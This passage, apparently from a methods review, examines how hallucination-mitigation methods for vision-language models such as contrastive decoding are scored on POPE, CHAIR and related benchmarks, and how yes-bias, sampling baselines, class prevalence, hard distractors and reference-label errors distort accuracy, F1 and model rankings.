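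Yin and colleagues conclude from this that contrastive decoding does not mitigate hallucination. Matching scores are not enough to support that conclusion, because a genuine method and a sham could reach the same accuracy in different ways. The shams prove that a higher POPE accuracy is not evidence of mitigation. The error rates are needed to establish that VCD made LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinate more on these questions.

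The forced "yes" also helps check the fall in d', because it only moves the decision threshold and can't affect how well the model separates present from absent objects. Yet its d' is 0.08 to 0.10 lower than without mitigation. This suggests that the evidence is more spread out for present objects than for absent ones, whereas d' assumes equal spread. With a spread ratio s of 0.75, the alternative measure d_a is nearly identical for no mitigation and forced "yes". VCD's d_a is still lower than with no mitigation, at 2.38 against 2.54 on the random version and 1.85 against 1.94 on the adversarial one, though the adversarial difference is small enough to be due to chance. These figures are no evidence that VCD improves discrimination, and on the random version it seems to make it slightly worse.

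### Replacing the correction with a constant

A method that suppresses hallucination has to treat a false "yes" differently from a true one. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested whether contrastive decoding does this. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images and selected the ones it answered "yes". For VCD, 257 of these answers were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. They then measured how far each method moved the margin.

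Their main statistic is an AUC (area under the ROC curve), which here is the probability that the method pushes a randomly chosen false "yes" further away from "yes" than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 0.5 means the push is unrelated to hallucination.

| | AUC | Mean shift on false "yes" | Mean shift on true "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
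| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC is indistinguishable from chance. SID's AUC is higher, but SID still pushes most hallucinations towards "yes", only less strongly than it pushes correct answers. ICD pushes in the right direction on average, but its effect is tiny compared with the median margin of 3.16, so it can rarely change an answer.

The test could have detected a selective method, because an artificial shift that Bendre and colleagues built to suppress "yes" for objects that were probably absent had an AUC of about 0.88. The model also contained the information needed for such a correction. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values could tell present objects from absent ones by the eighth of its 32 layers. The corrupted pass retained much of this information, and Bendre and colleagues suggest that the subtraction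 therefore cancels most of it.

They also replaced the contrastive correction with a single constant added to the margin of every question. The best constant, +0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding without any correction and 85.89% for SID, the best contrastive method. A positive constant can only change answers from "no" to "yes", so the gain of 1.4 points over greedy decoding came without removing any hallucinations.

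Choosing the best constant on the same questions used to measure its accuracy slightly favors the constant. A fairer comparison replaces each method's shifts with their own average, which requires no tuning. This raised VCD's accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48% and SID's from 85.89% to 86.43%, and lowered ICD's from 85.04% to 84.93%. The variation in VCD's shifts from question to question therefore lowered its accuracy.

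Converting the published yes ratios as before gives a false-yes rate of 5.7% for greedy decoding, which matches the count of 257 hallucinations among 4,500 absent objects. The rate rises to 13.2% with VCD and 8.4% with SID, but falls to 5.0% with ICD. Recall is also slightly lower with ICD, so ICD makes this model a little less likely to answer "yes". The direction of the shift depends on the kind of corruption, and not every contrastive method produces a yes-bias.

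### A baseline that samples

The comparisons so far used greedy decoding with and without the contrast. Leng and colleagues used sampling for both VCD and their baseline. This creates a second confound, because sampling lowers accuracy on yes/no questions and part of VCD reverses that loss.

Yin and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B, asked about a cell phone that is not in the picture, assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes". Greedy decoding always answers correctly, but sampling hallucinates a phone 8.8% of the time. The plausibility constraint removes any candidate with less than a tenth of the top probability. The cutoff here is 9.12%, so the constraint removes "yes" and the model always answers "no". The constraint was meant to keep absurd words out of the text, but here it prevents a hallucination without any contrast.

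To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues applied the constraint to ordinary sampling with no corrupted pass. These are their accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO images, with false-yes rates calculated as before:

| | Random: accuracy | Random: false-yes rate | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: false-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 6.2% | 80.2% | 13.0% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 85.4% | 4.4% | 81.8% | 11.5% |
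| VCD with sampling | 87.8% | 8.6% | 81.1% | 21.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 2.1% | 83.6% | 9.0% |

On the random version, VCD scores 4.2 points higher than sampling and 0.7 points higher than greedy decoding, but its false-yes rate is four times that of greedy decoding. On the adversarial version, VCD does better than sampling but worse than the constraint alone, and greedy decoding does better than all three.

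Yin and colleagues overstate part of this argument when they write that the constraint reduces sampling to greedy decoding and accounts for nearly all of the gains. With two possible answers and β = 0.1, the constraint removes the less likely answer only if its probability is below one in eleven. Otherwise, the answer is still sampled. In the table, the constraint closes about half of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding. On the random version, it explains 1.8 of VCD's 4.2 points, and the shift towards "yes" probably accounts for much of the rest. They also write that the constraint's effect on GQA images is about 2.5%, but in their results it ranges from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

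### What happens in captions

Captions have no yes ratio, so a shift towards "yes" can't improve a CHAIR score. If contrastive decoding suppressed hallucinated objects, it should do so here as well. Yin and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues both tested this. Lower scores are better:

| | CHAIRs, Yin and colleagues | CHAIRi, Yin and colleagues | CHAIRs, Bendre and colleagues | CHAIRi, Bendre and colleagues |
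|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.6% | 7.2% | 50.0% | 13.9% |
| Sampling | 23.2% | 7.7% | 57.4% | 17.3% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 22.4% | 7.4% | 53.4% | 16.3% |
| VCD with sampling | 25.8% | 8.3% | 57.2% | 17.4% |
| SID with sampling | 25.2% | 7.9% | 51.8% | 15.0% |

Greedy decoding has the lowest scores in both papers. SID looks worse than plain sampling in one paper and clearly better in the other. Greedy decoding also did best in Bendre and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and the constraint alone did nearly as well. Yin and colleagues also applied VCD and SID with greedy decoding, and CHAIRs rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID.

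The absolute values differ by more than a factor of two between the papers, most likely because of caption length. Bendre and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions and allowed up to 1,024 tokens. Longer captions give a model more chances to mention an object that isn't in the image, and CHAIRs counts a caption as hallucinated if it contains even one. Yin and colleagues don't state a prompt or a length limit, but their scores are typical of much shorter captions.

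CHAIR scores also depend on the program that computes them. Shin (2026), in *BTS*, prompted LLaVA-1.5-7B for detailed descriptions with greedy decoding and got a CHAIRs of 51.4%, close to Bendre and colleagues' 50.0%, but a CHAIRi of 25.7%, nearly twice theirs. Shin had rewritten the synonym list that maps words to objects, and warns against comparing the values with other papers. CHAIR scores can therefore be compared within each of these studies but not between them.

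As a noise control for captions, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive correction with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, and left the constraint in place. CHAIRs was 51.4% with the noise that imitated VCD and 57.2% with VCD itself. For SID, the corresponding figures were 51.5% and 51.8%. Their description leaves unclear whether they added one random number to all candidate words at each step. If they did, it would cancel out and leave only sampling with the constraint. Under either reading, the noise contains no information about the image, and the control did at least as well as the two-pass methods.

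### The case for contrastive decoding

Some models are too reluctant to answer "yes", and correcting that is a legitimate improvement. *SDCD* (2026) reports that one of the models it tested had a precision of 98.4% but a recall of only 64.5% on random COCO questions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports weak recall in all the models it tested, and suggests that the training data may bias them towards "no". For a user who mainly wants fewer missed objects, VCD's extra "yes" answers on the random version are useful. But they reduce omissions rather than hallucinations, and adding a constant in favour of "yes" achieves the same with one pass instead of two.

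The evidence against selectivity is also stronger for VCD than for SID. SID's AUC of 0.691 is clearly above chance. Among the ten most likely candidates at each step of a LLaVA caption, SID raised the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowered those of 61% of the hallucinated ones, as a contrastive method should. Bendre and colleagues examined nine combinations of model and method, and this was the only one that clearly showed this pattern.

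Their analysis of layers and margins covers one model and one benchmark. The AUC also includes only questions that the model had answered "yes", so it would not detect a method that helps by correcting false "no" answers. The constant-shift control covers all questions, and there SID still did worse than applying its average shift to every question.

InstructBLIP may be an exception to the pattern. Leng and colleagues' figures imply that VCD lowered its false-yes rate on the adversarial version from 27.3% to 20.3%, with recall almost unchanged at 79%. This is a real reduction in hallucination, but the baseline was sampling. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested this model, so it is unclear how much of the reduction would remain if the baseline were greedy decoding.

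The most substantial defence is *CONCOR*, which accepts that POPE can reward a bias towards "yes" and replaces yes/no questions with multiple-choice ones. Each of its 2,000 main questions lists one object in the image and four that are not. Before applying any constraint, the benchmark measures whether the contrast raises the real object's score relative to the others.

| | Questions where the contrast favours the real object | Accuracy |
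|---|---|---|
| Sampling | | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% |

AvisC (Attentional Vision Calibration) is a newer method whose corrupted pass keeps only the parts of the image that draw unusually high attention. Raising α from 1 to 3 increased accuracy further for ICD and AvisC, to 83.2% and 87.2%, but lowered it to 63.3% for VCD. The results in *CONCOR* therefore support the critics' view of VCD but not of contrastive decoding as a whole.

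*CONCOR* measures its accuracy gains against sampling, so the second confound remains. A contrast that only exaggerated the model's existing preferences would favour the real object whenever the model already did, so it would make sampled answers more accurate but leave greedy answers unchanged. *CONCOR* also reports that AvisC raised recall on POPE from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the false-yes rate from 8.1% to 7.0%. Bendre and colleagues' figures for the same model and benchmark with plain greedy decoding are 76.7% and 5.7%. The two implementations may differ, but on these numbers greedy decoding is better than AvisC on both measures.

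### Newer methods and the same controls

Sampling baselines were still in use in 2026. On random COCO questions with LLaVA-1.5, *SDCD* reports 85.9% accuracy for its method, 82.9% for "regular" decoding and 84.9% for VCD. All three are below the 87.1% that Yin and colleagues got from greedy decoding alone.

*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports improvements on both POPE and CHAIR under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding removes the sampling confound but does not rule out a shift in the threshold for answering "yes". On POPE's adversarial version, the greedy baseline has an accuracy of 79.1% and an F1 of 80.95%, which implies a yes ratio of about 60%. A method that only answered "no" more often might well improve on those scores.

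*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) compares its method with greedy decoding and reports the yes-ratio gap, a measure of how unbalanced the answers are, alongside accuracy and F1. Readers can therefore see how much the balance of answers has changed. A smaller gap is not by itself evidence of better discrimination, because answering by coin toss would produce no gap on average. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports its largest gains on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which both have a strong yes-bias, and recommends interpreting those gains as recovery from a biased baseline.

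The software that reads the answers can also make a model appear biased towards "yes". Some evaluations compare the scores of two vocabulary entries, one for "yes" and one for "no", instead of reading the generated text. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's vocabulary has several entries for each word, depending on capitals and a preceding space. In 9,000 questions, the model never chose either of the lower-case entries without a space. On the adversarial version of POPE, a program that compared those two entries misread 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". This raised the measured yes ratio from 45% to 76% and lowered F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%, although the model's answers were the same.

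That 6.1-point difference is larger than the adversarial gain in five of the six mitigation papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the six states how it read the answers, so nobody can tell whether the problem affected them. Jayakumar and Thilak also tried nine corrections of their own, three of them contrastive, and none beat greedy decoding.

The closest thing to a contrastive method that passes these controls is in Shin's study, which removes the image from the corrupted pass altogether instead of adding noise. Shin compared it with greedy decoding on 2,400 adversarial questions, using LLaVA-1.5-7B:

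| | Accuracy | False "yes" answers | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 83.6% | 141 | 253 |
| Contrast with a noised image | 80.7% | 220 | 243 |
| Contrast with no image | 84.5% | 125 | 247 |

Removing the image reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold alone cannot do. It corrected 38 answers and made 16 correct ones wrong, a small but statistically significant improvement. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, both kinds of error also fell on the adversarial version. In captions, however, the same method raised the 7B model's CHAIRi from 25.7% to 28.2%. On a third model, LLaVA-NeXT, the method changed 69 answers, all from "no" to "yes". Accuracy rose on every version of POPE, but false "yes" answers rose too, from 40 to 53 on the adversarial one. Shin warns against reading the accuracy gain as fewer hallucinations.

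## How the mix of questions changes the score

Half of the objects that POPE asks about are present in the image. This share, called the prevalence, differs between tests and is rarely one half in ordinary use. A change in prevalence changes precision and F1, and usually accuracy, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. The "no" questions also vary in difficulty between tests, which can change the ranking of models just as much.

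### The effect of prevalence

Suppose a model affirms 90% of present objects and 10% of absent ones. If 500 of 1,000 questions concern present objects, it gives 450 correct "yes" answers and 50 false ones. If only 10 do, it gives 9 correct "yes" answers and 99 false ones. In general, at prevalence π:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-yes rate]

| Prevalence | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
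|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.8% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 94.2% | 90.0% | 64.3% | 15.3% |
| F1 of always answering "yes" | 94.7% | 66.7% | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy of always giving the majority answer | 90.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 79.2% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 55.0% |
| MCC | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

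At 90% prevalence, a model that ignores the image and always answers "yes" has a higher F1 than the model in the table. At 1% prevalence, a model that always answers "no" has higher accuracy. Accuracy is constant in the table only because the model is right equally often about present and absent objects. For most models, accuracy rises as the class they handle better becomes more common.

Prevalence can therefore change which model ranks higher. On the adversarial version of POPE, InternVL2.5-26B had higher recall than PaliGemma2-10B but also a much higher false-yes rate. If those rates stayed the same and only 10% of the objects asked about were present, PaliGemma2-10B would lead on accuracy (93.2% to 77.7%) and on F1 (69.9% to 45.6%). At 90% prevalence, InternVL2.5-26B would lead on both. The F1 ranking switches at a prevalence of about 48% and the accuracy ranking at about 56%. The two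 metrics rank these models differently only between those points, a range that includes POPE's 50% prevalence.

### Which class counts as positive

AMBER's positive class is "no" rather than "yes", so its recall is the share of false suggestions that the model rejects. In hallucination detection, where a program checks another model's text, the positive class is "hallucinated". High recall therefore means few omissions on POPE, few hallucinations on AMBER, and few missed errors in detection.

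AMBER's classes are also unbalanced. It has 4,924 questions about the existence of objects, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. The answer to every existence question is "no". Wang and colleagues do not state the overall split, but their accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that about 66% of the true answers are "no". A model that always answered "no" would have an F1 of about 80%, higher than six of the nine models they tested, including LLaVA-1.5 (74.7%). But its accuracy would be 66%, higher than only three.

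Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They calculate accuracy over all questions so that a model can't get a high score just by rejecting everything. But the overall AMBER Score uses F1 and leaves accuracy out.

The correct answer to every existence question is "no", so a "no" can never be wrong and precision is close to 100% for every model. F1 then depends only on recall, and it makes errors look smaller. GPT-4V wrongly affirmed 10.4% of the absent objects and still had an F1 of 94.5%. Wang and colleagues interpret the gap between precision and recall on these questions as a sign of yes-bias, but any model that makes mistakes on them will show such a gap.

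They also report yes ratios, including 71.8% for CogVLM. That figure seems to cover only the attribute questions, about half of which have the answer "yes". CogVLM's precision and recall imply a yes ratio of about 55% over all of AMBER's questions. That would be close to balanced on POPE, but only about 34% of the true answers on AMBER are "yes". The yes percentage difference corrects for this by subtracting the true share of "yes" answers from the model's share, which gives CogVLM a surplus of about 21 points. A difference of zero doesn't show that a model is accurate, since it could get the same result by guessing "yes" at the right rate.

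*HallusionBench* (2023) addresses bias through the design of its 1,129 yes/no questions. Nearly half of its images are hand-edited, so that the same question can be asked about an original image and an altered one. Question-pair accuracy gives credit only if the model gets every question in a group right. If a group has two questions with opposite answers, always answering "yes" scores 0% and tossing a coin scores 25%. According to *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), GPT-4V scored 31.4% and every other model in the original evaluation scored below 16%. One would expect scores below 25% from models that often repeat the same answer regardless of the image.

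### Measures that give both classes equal weight

Recall and the false-yes rate are each calculated within one class, so adding questions of either class at the same difficulty leaves balanced accuracy unchanged. The harmonic mean of recall and (1 − false-yes rate) is also unaffected by the mix of questions, but it penalizes uneven performance more heavily. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0% on the harmonic mean and 50% on balanced accuracy.

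Macro-F1 and MCC account for both classes but still depend on prevalence, as the table above shows. MCC falls from 0.80 to 0.26 as prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, although the model discriminates equally well throughout. MCC still fairly summarizes how closely the answers and the truth agree on a given test, but comparing it across tests with different prevalences is unsafe.

| Measure | Changes with prevalence? | What it can hide |
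|---|---|---|
| Recall | No | False "yes" answers |
| False-yes rate | No | Omissions |
| Balanced accuracy, harmonic mean | No | How many "yes" answers are wrong when positives are rare |
| d' | No | Where the decision threshold lies |
| Accuracy | Usually | Failure on the rarer class |
| Precision | Yes | Omissions |
| F1 | Yes | Correct answers on the negative class |
| Macro-F1, MCC | Yes | Which kind of error is responsible |

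Developers can also balance the test so that "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions. Liu and colleagues did this for their test of artistic influence because earlier, unbalanced benchmarks had rewarded trivial "yes" answers. Balancing makes F1 and accuracy easier to interpret, but the resulting precision applies only at 50% prevalence. Estimating precision in real use requires recall, the false-yes rate and the prevalence expected in that use.

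### Easy and hard negatives

None of these measures corrects for how hard the "no" questions are. POPE isolates this effect, because all three of its versions contain the same questions about present objects. The table shows three of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, under the original labels:

| | Recall | False "yes" answers, random | False "yes" answers, adversarial | F1 and rank, random | F1 and rank, adversarial |
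|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 95.9% | 107 | 506 | 94.5% (3rd) | 83.5% (17th) |
| Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 22 | 132 | 91.7% (9th) | 88.3% (1st) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 81.7% | 20 | 103 | 89.3% (13th) | 86.6% (4th) |

InternVL2.5-26B-MPO drops from third place to last on the random version, even though its answers about present objects stay the same. False "yes" answers are so rare on that version that F1 mostly measures recall. The six models with the lowest recall take the last six places, in order of recall.

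Even d', which does not depend on prevalence, falls from 3.2 to 2.2 for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO between the two versions. This measure of sensitivity describes how well a model separates a particular set of present objects from a particular set of absent ones, so changing either set can change it.

Newer benchmarks use harder negatives than POPE's. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, argue that POPE's adversarial version is too easy for recent models because it relies on statistics about object categories and ignores what is in the particular image. They call a question about something false a distractor, and define a good one as one that is likely to make a model hallucinate. Their benchmark, HOPE, chooses distractors in four ways:

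- Co-occurrence picks absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the image, as in POPE's adversarial version.
- Similarity picks absent objects whose names are close in meaning to those of objects in the image.
- Content-aware search uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to pick the absent objects that best match this image.
- Description-based search combines an object that is present with a false description, such as "red car" for a car of another colour, and again uses CLIP to find the most misleading combination.

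Xie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 images with the first three methods, asking about the same present objects each time. For every model, precision was highest with co-occurrence, lower with similarity, and lowest with content-aware search. LLaVA-NeXT's precision fell from 81.9% to 76.5% to 71.5%, while its recall stayed at 77.0%. Since there were equal numbers of present and absent objects, these figures imply that its false-yes rate rose from about 17% with co-occurrence to 31% with content-aware search.

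When they combined the three sets of distractors, precision fell much further, to between 54.5% and 67.8%. They take this as evidence that the methods complement each other and together make a very hard test. A more likely explanation for most of the drop is that the combined set has a higher proportion of absent objects. The paper does not give their number, but three sets of six would make 18 per image, against six present objects. With the false-yes rates from the separate tests, that ratio alone would lower precision to between 52% and 64%. The combined distractors may therefore be no harder than the separate ones.

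The description-based results are more convincing, because recall and class balance stayed about the same as on POPE. Precision was 9 to 24 points lower than on POPE's adversarial version. InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision had similar false-yes rates on POPE, about 10% and 9%, but with false descriptions these rose to about 21% and 42%. Qwen2.5-VL went from last of the six models by F1 to third.

However, these questions test more than POPE, which tests only whether an object is present. A model that says there is a red car when the car is blue has recognised the car but got its colour wrong. Harder distractors also make faulty labels more of a problem, because an object that fits the image well may be there even if it is labelled absent. The false-yes rate on questions selected to mislead is also weak evidence of how often a model would hallucinate in ordinary use.

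### When the task is to detect hallucinations

Detectors usually assign each sentence or response a score for how likely it is to be hallucinated. Researchers can then avoid choosing a threshold by reporting an area under a curve. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random hallucinated item scores higher than a random clean one, so it does not depend on prevalence, the share of items that are hallucinated. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does depend on prevalence, because precision does.

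Consider a detector with a d' of 2 and equally spread scores for hallucinated and clean items:

| Share of items that are hallucinated | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUPRC | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| AUPRC of random scores | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

When hallucinations are rare, a detector can have an excellent AUROC even though most of its warnings would be false, which a low AUPRC would reveal. When hallucinations are common, even random scores get a high AUPRC, so AUPRC is hard to interpret without that baseline. AUROC is better for comparing detectors across datasets, and AUPRC is better for judging whether a detector would be useful at a known hallucination rate.

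Curve-based metrics are not available for every detector. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, compare programs that mark the exact unsupported words in a text. Several of these programs output only the marked words, without the comparable confidence scores needed to draw a curve. Huang and Lane chose F1 because earlier work used it and because the large number of clean words does not dominate it. They considered balanced accuracy and macro-F1 less suitable because both also reward correct decisions about clean words, while their goal is to find the hallucinated ones.

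F1 still depends heavily on the share of words that are hallucinated, which ranges from 3% to 46.6% across the datasets in *SHAM-Bench*. The table shows results on four of these datasets for PsiloQA (a detector trained on synthetic data) and for GPT-5-mini with a prompt. The share of hallucinated words determines the highest possible F1 for flagging every word.

| Dataset | Hallucinated words | Flagging every word, F1 at most | PsiloQA, F1 | GPT-5-mini, F1 |
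|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, descriptions of data | 4.0% | 8% | 8.9% | 52.8% |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 4.1% | 8% | 7.2% | 60.3% |
| Mu-SHROOM, question answering | 32.6% | 49% | 55.6% | 64.2% |
| Zhou, summaries | 46.6% | 64% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

PsiloQA's F1 is more than six times as high on the last two datasets as on the first two, but never far above the F1 that flagging everything could achieve. Huang and Lane attribute its pattern of results to over-prediction, and note that 96% of its training examples contained hallucinations. GPT-5-mini scores far higher than PsiloQA where hallucinations are rare, but slightly lower on the Zhou summaries, where flagging too much lowers F1 only slightly.

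The score also depends on the mix because they calculate F1 for each response and then take the mean. Their results for clean responses imply that a detector gets full marks on one if it flags nothing. A detector that never flags anything would therefore do well on a dataset of mostly clean responses, but its F1 would be 0 if all the words were pooled first.

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports MCC alongside F1 because of class imbalance. Its benchmark was built by using a language model to insert false claims into peer reviews of scientific papers. On the task of deciding whether a whole review contained a hallucination, GPT-5.2 had a higher F1 than Qwen3-32B (0.68 to 0.62) but a lower MCC (0.21 to 0.25). About half of these reviews contained hallucinations, so always answering "hallucinated" would give an F1 of 0.67, almost the same as GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's precision and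 recall imply that it flagged about 73% of the clean reviews, compared with 36% for Qwen3-32B, so MCC gives the more useful ranking here.

Lin and colleagues also tested detectors on 1,161 real reviews, in which two experts had found 20 hallucinations, a prevalence of 1.7%. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on their synthetic data had a precision of 87% on the balanced synthetic reviews from the same conference. On the real reviews, it found all 20 hallucinations but also flagged 252 clean reviews, so its precision was 7%. Its false-yes rate rose from about 13% to 22%, but the lower prevalence caused most of the drop in precision. Even if recall and the false-yes rate had stayed the same as in the synthetic test, precision would have fallen to about 10%.

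Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt, found 17 of the 20 and flagged about three clean reviews. The two systems look similar on balanced accuracy, at 92% for Claude and 89% for the trained detector. But Claude's precision was 85%, compared with 7% for the detector, and its MCC was 0.85, compared with 0.24. Lin and colleagues propose using the trained detector as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model checking the 272 reviews it flags. That is reasonable if a missed hallucination is much worse than an unnecessary check, but if a conference sent the detector's warnings straight to reviewers, more than nine in ten would be wrong.

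## How errors in the reference labels change rankings

Every metric discussed so far compares a model's answers with reference labels and treats the labels as correct. Some labels are wrong, and the errors are often biased towards one answer. Models with the same bias are then scored as correct when they make the same errors.

### Relabelling POPE

POPE takes its labels from the COCO annotations. Neuhaus and Hein had two people look at all 500 images again and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question:

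| POPE's label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same questions in every version) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all versions | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from similar or related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. Wrong "no" labels usually occurred because annotators had overlooked something small or half hidden, such as people in the background. In ambiguous cases, the right label depends on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear". The corrected benchmark, RePOPE, reverses the wrong labels and leaves out the ambiguous questions.

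If POPE labels a scooter as a motorcycle, a model that says the picture contains a motorcycle is hallucinating but is scored as a true positive, and a model that correctly answers "no" is scored as a false negative. About 140 of the 1,500 "yes" labels are wrong in this way. The opposite error, a "no" label for an object that is in the picture, favours models that say "no", but it affects only about 5 to 40 of the 1,500 "no" labels, depending on the version. The original labels therefore favoured models that readily say "yes".

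Results for two models from the same family show the size of the effect. Arrows go from results under the original labels to results under the corrected ones, and ranks are out of 17 models.

| | InternVL2.5-26B | InternVL2.5-78B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes ratio, original labels | 54.0% | 43.7% |
| Omissions, random version | 98 → 9 | 254 → 69 |
| Hallucinations, random version | 60 → 111 | 12 → 33 |
| Mean F1 over the three versions | 90.1% → 91.3% | 88.7% → 94.1% |
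| Rank by mean F1 | 1st → 10th | 12th → 2nd |

In at least 185 of the larger model's 254 supposed omissions, the object was absent or its presence was doubtful. At least 51 of the smaller model's answers that POPE had counted as true positives were hallucinations.

The other models follow the same pattern. The eight with the highest yes ratios all lost places. Of the remaining nine, eight gained places and Ovis2-8B fell from 2nd to 3rd. Neuhaus and Hein note that the rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same, so the corrections mainly changed the balance between precision and recall in F1.

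On the adversarial version, InternVL2.5-26B had a narrow F1 lead over PaliGemma2-10B with the original labels. With the corrected labels, PaliGemma2-10B leads by 91.0% to 87.7%. The sensitivity ranking also reverses, but in the opposite direction. PaliGemma2-10B had the higher d' before the correction, at 2.42 to 2.22, and InternVL2.5-26B now has the higher d', at 3.09 to 2.88. This new gap could easily be due to chance because InternVL2.5-26B has only 13 omissions left, but PaliGemma2-10B's earlier lead in sensitivity is gone.

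The corrected set is no longer balanced. The random version now has 1,159 "yes" questions and 1,615 "no" questions, so a model that always answers "no" scores 58% accuracy instead of 50%. Accuracy therefore gives more weight to absent objects, and Neuhaus and Hein warn readers to interpret it with care. On the adversarial version, PaliGemma2-10B leads InternVL2.5-26B by 4.5 points on accuracy but by 3.0 on balanced accuracy.

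F1 also depends on the balance of "yes" and "no" questions. Reweighting the corrected results to equal numbers of each moves InternVL2.5-26B from 10th to 8th and InternVL2.5-78B from 2nd to 3rd, so the new balance explains only a small part of the change in their ranks.

The wrong labels may also have made VCD look better than it is. VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's recall from about 76% to 85% by making it answer "yes" more often. PaliGemma-3B's recall was 77.3%, close to LLaVA-1.5-7B's without VCD, and at least 199 of its 340 supposed omissions no longer counted as omissions under the corrected labels. If LLaVA-1.5-7B's omissions are similar, some of the extra "yes" answers that POPE counted as correct were hallucinations.

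Label errors don't always reorder models this much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines image-classification benchmarks built from images that models had got wrong, which also selects for wrong labels. On a sample of 598 images, accepting the class that two judges proposed raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points, but the corrections changed rankings less than they changed accuracy. One likely reason is that a wrong class label penalises any model that recognises the object, while POPE's errors mostly penalise models that answer "no" more readily.

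### Wrong labels in text benchmarks

Fact-checking benchmarks test whether a model can tell if a document supports a statement. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 1,749 examples from 14 of these benchmarks and found that 6.7% had wrong labels and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from 2nd to 5th of nine by macro-F1, and OpenAI's o1 rose from 3rd to 2nd.

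Most of the errors here also wrongly marked supported statements as unsupported. After correction, the number of supported statements in one set of news summaries rose from 47 to 62, and the number of unsupported statements fell from 47 to 21. A careful checker scored against the original labels would have appeared to miss many hallucinations, when the statements were in fact supported.

This procedure is weaker than the one used for POPE. People inspected only 344 examples, and in each one at least one of four language models had disagreed with the original label. If all four models agreed with a wrong label, nobody would have found the error, so the corrections could only bring the labels closer to the models' answers. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them.

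*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with two summarisation benchmarks. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both disagreed with the benchmark's label, two human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on one benchmark and 87% on the other. The adjudicators, who also co-wrote the study, could see the models' reasons, which probably raised those percentages. Still, some of the original labels were very strict. On SummEval, a summary counted as hallucinated unless all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency.

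### Labels from word overlap

Many tests of hallucination detectors use no human labels. A program compares each answer with a short reference answer and labels it automatically. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests how much the choice of program matters. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, three sets of 3,610 to 4,150 questions. Each answer then got two labels:

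- ROUGE-L measures how many words the answer and the reference share in the same order. Answers that scored below 0.3 counted as hallucinations.
- GPT-4o-mini acted as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It classed each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and both of the last two counted as hallucinations.

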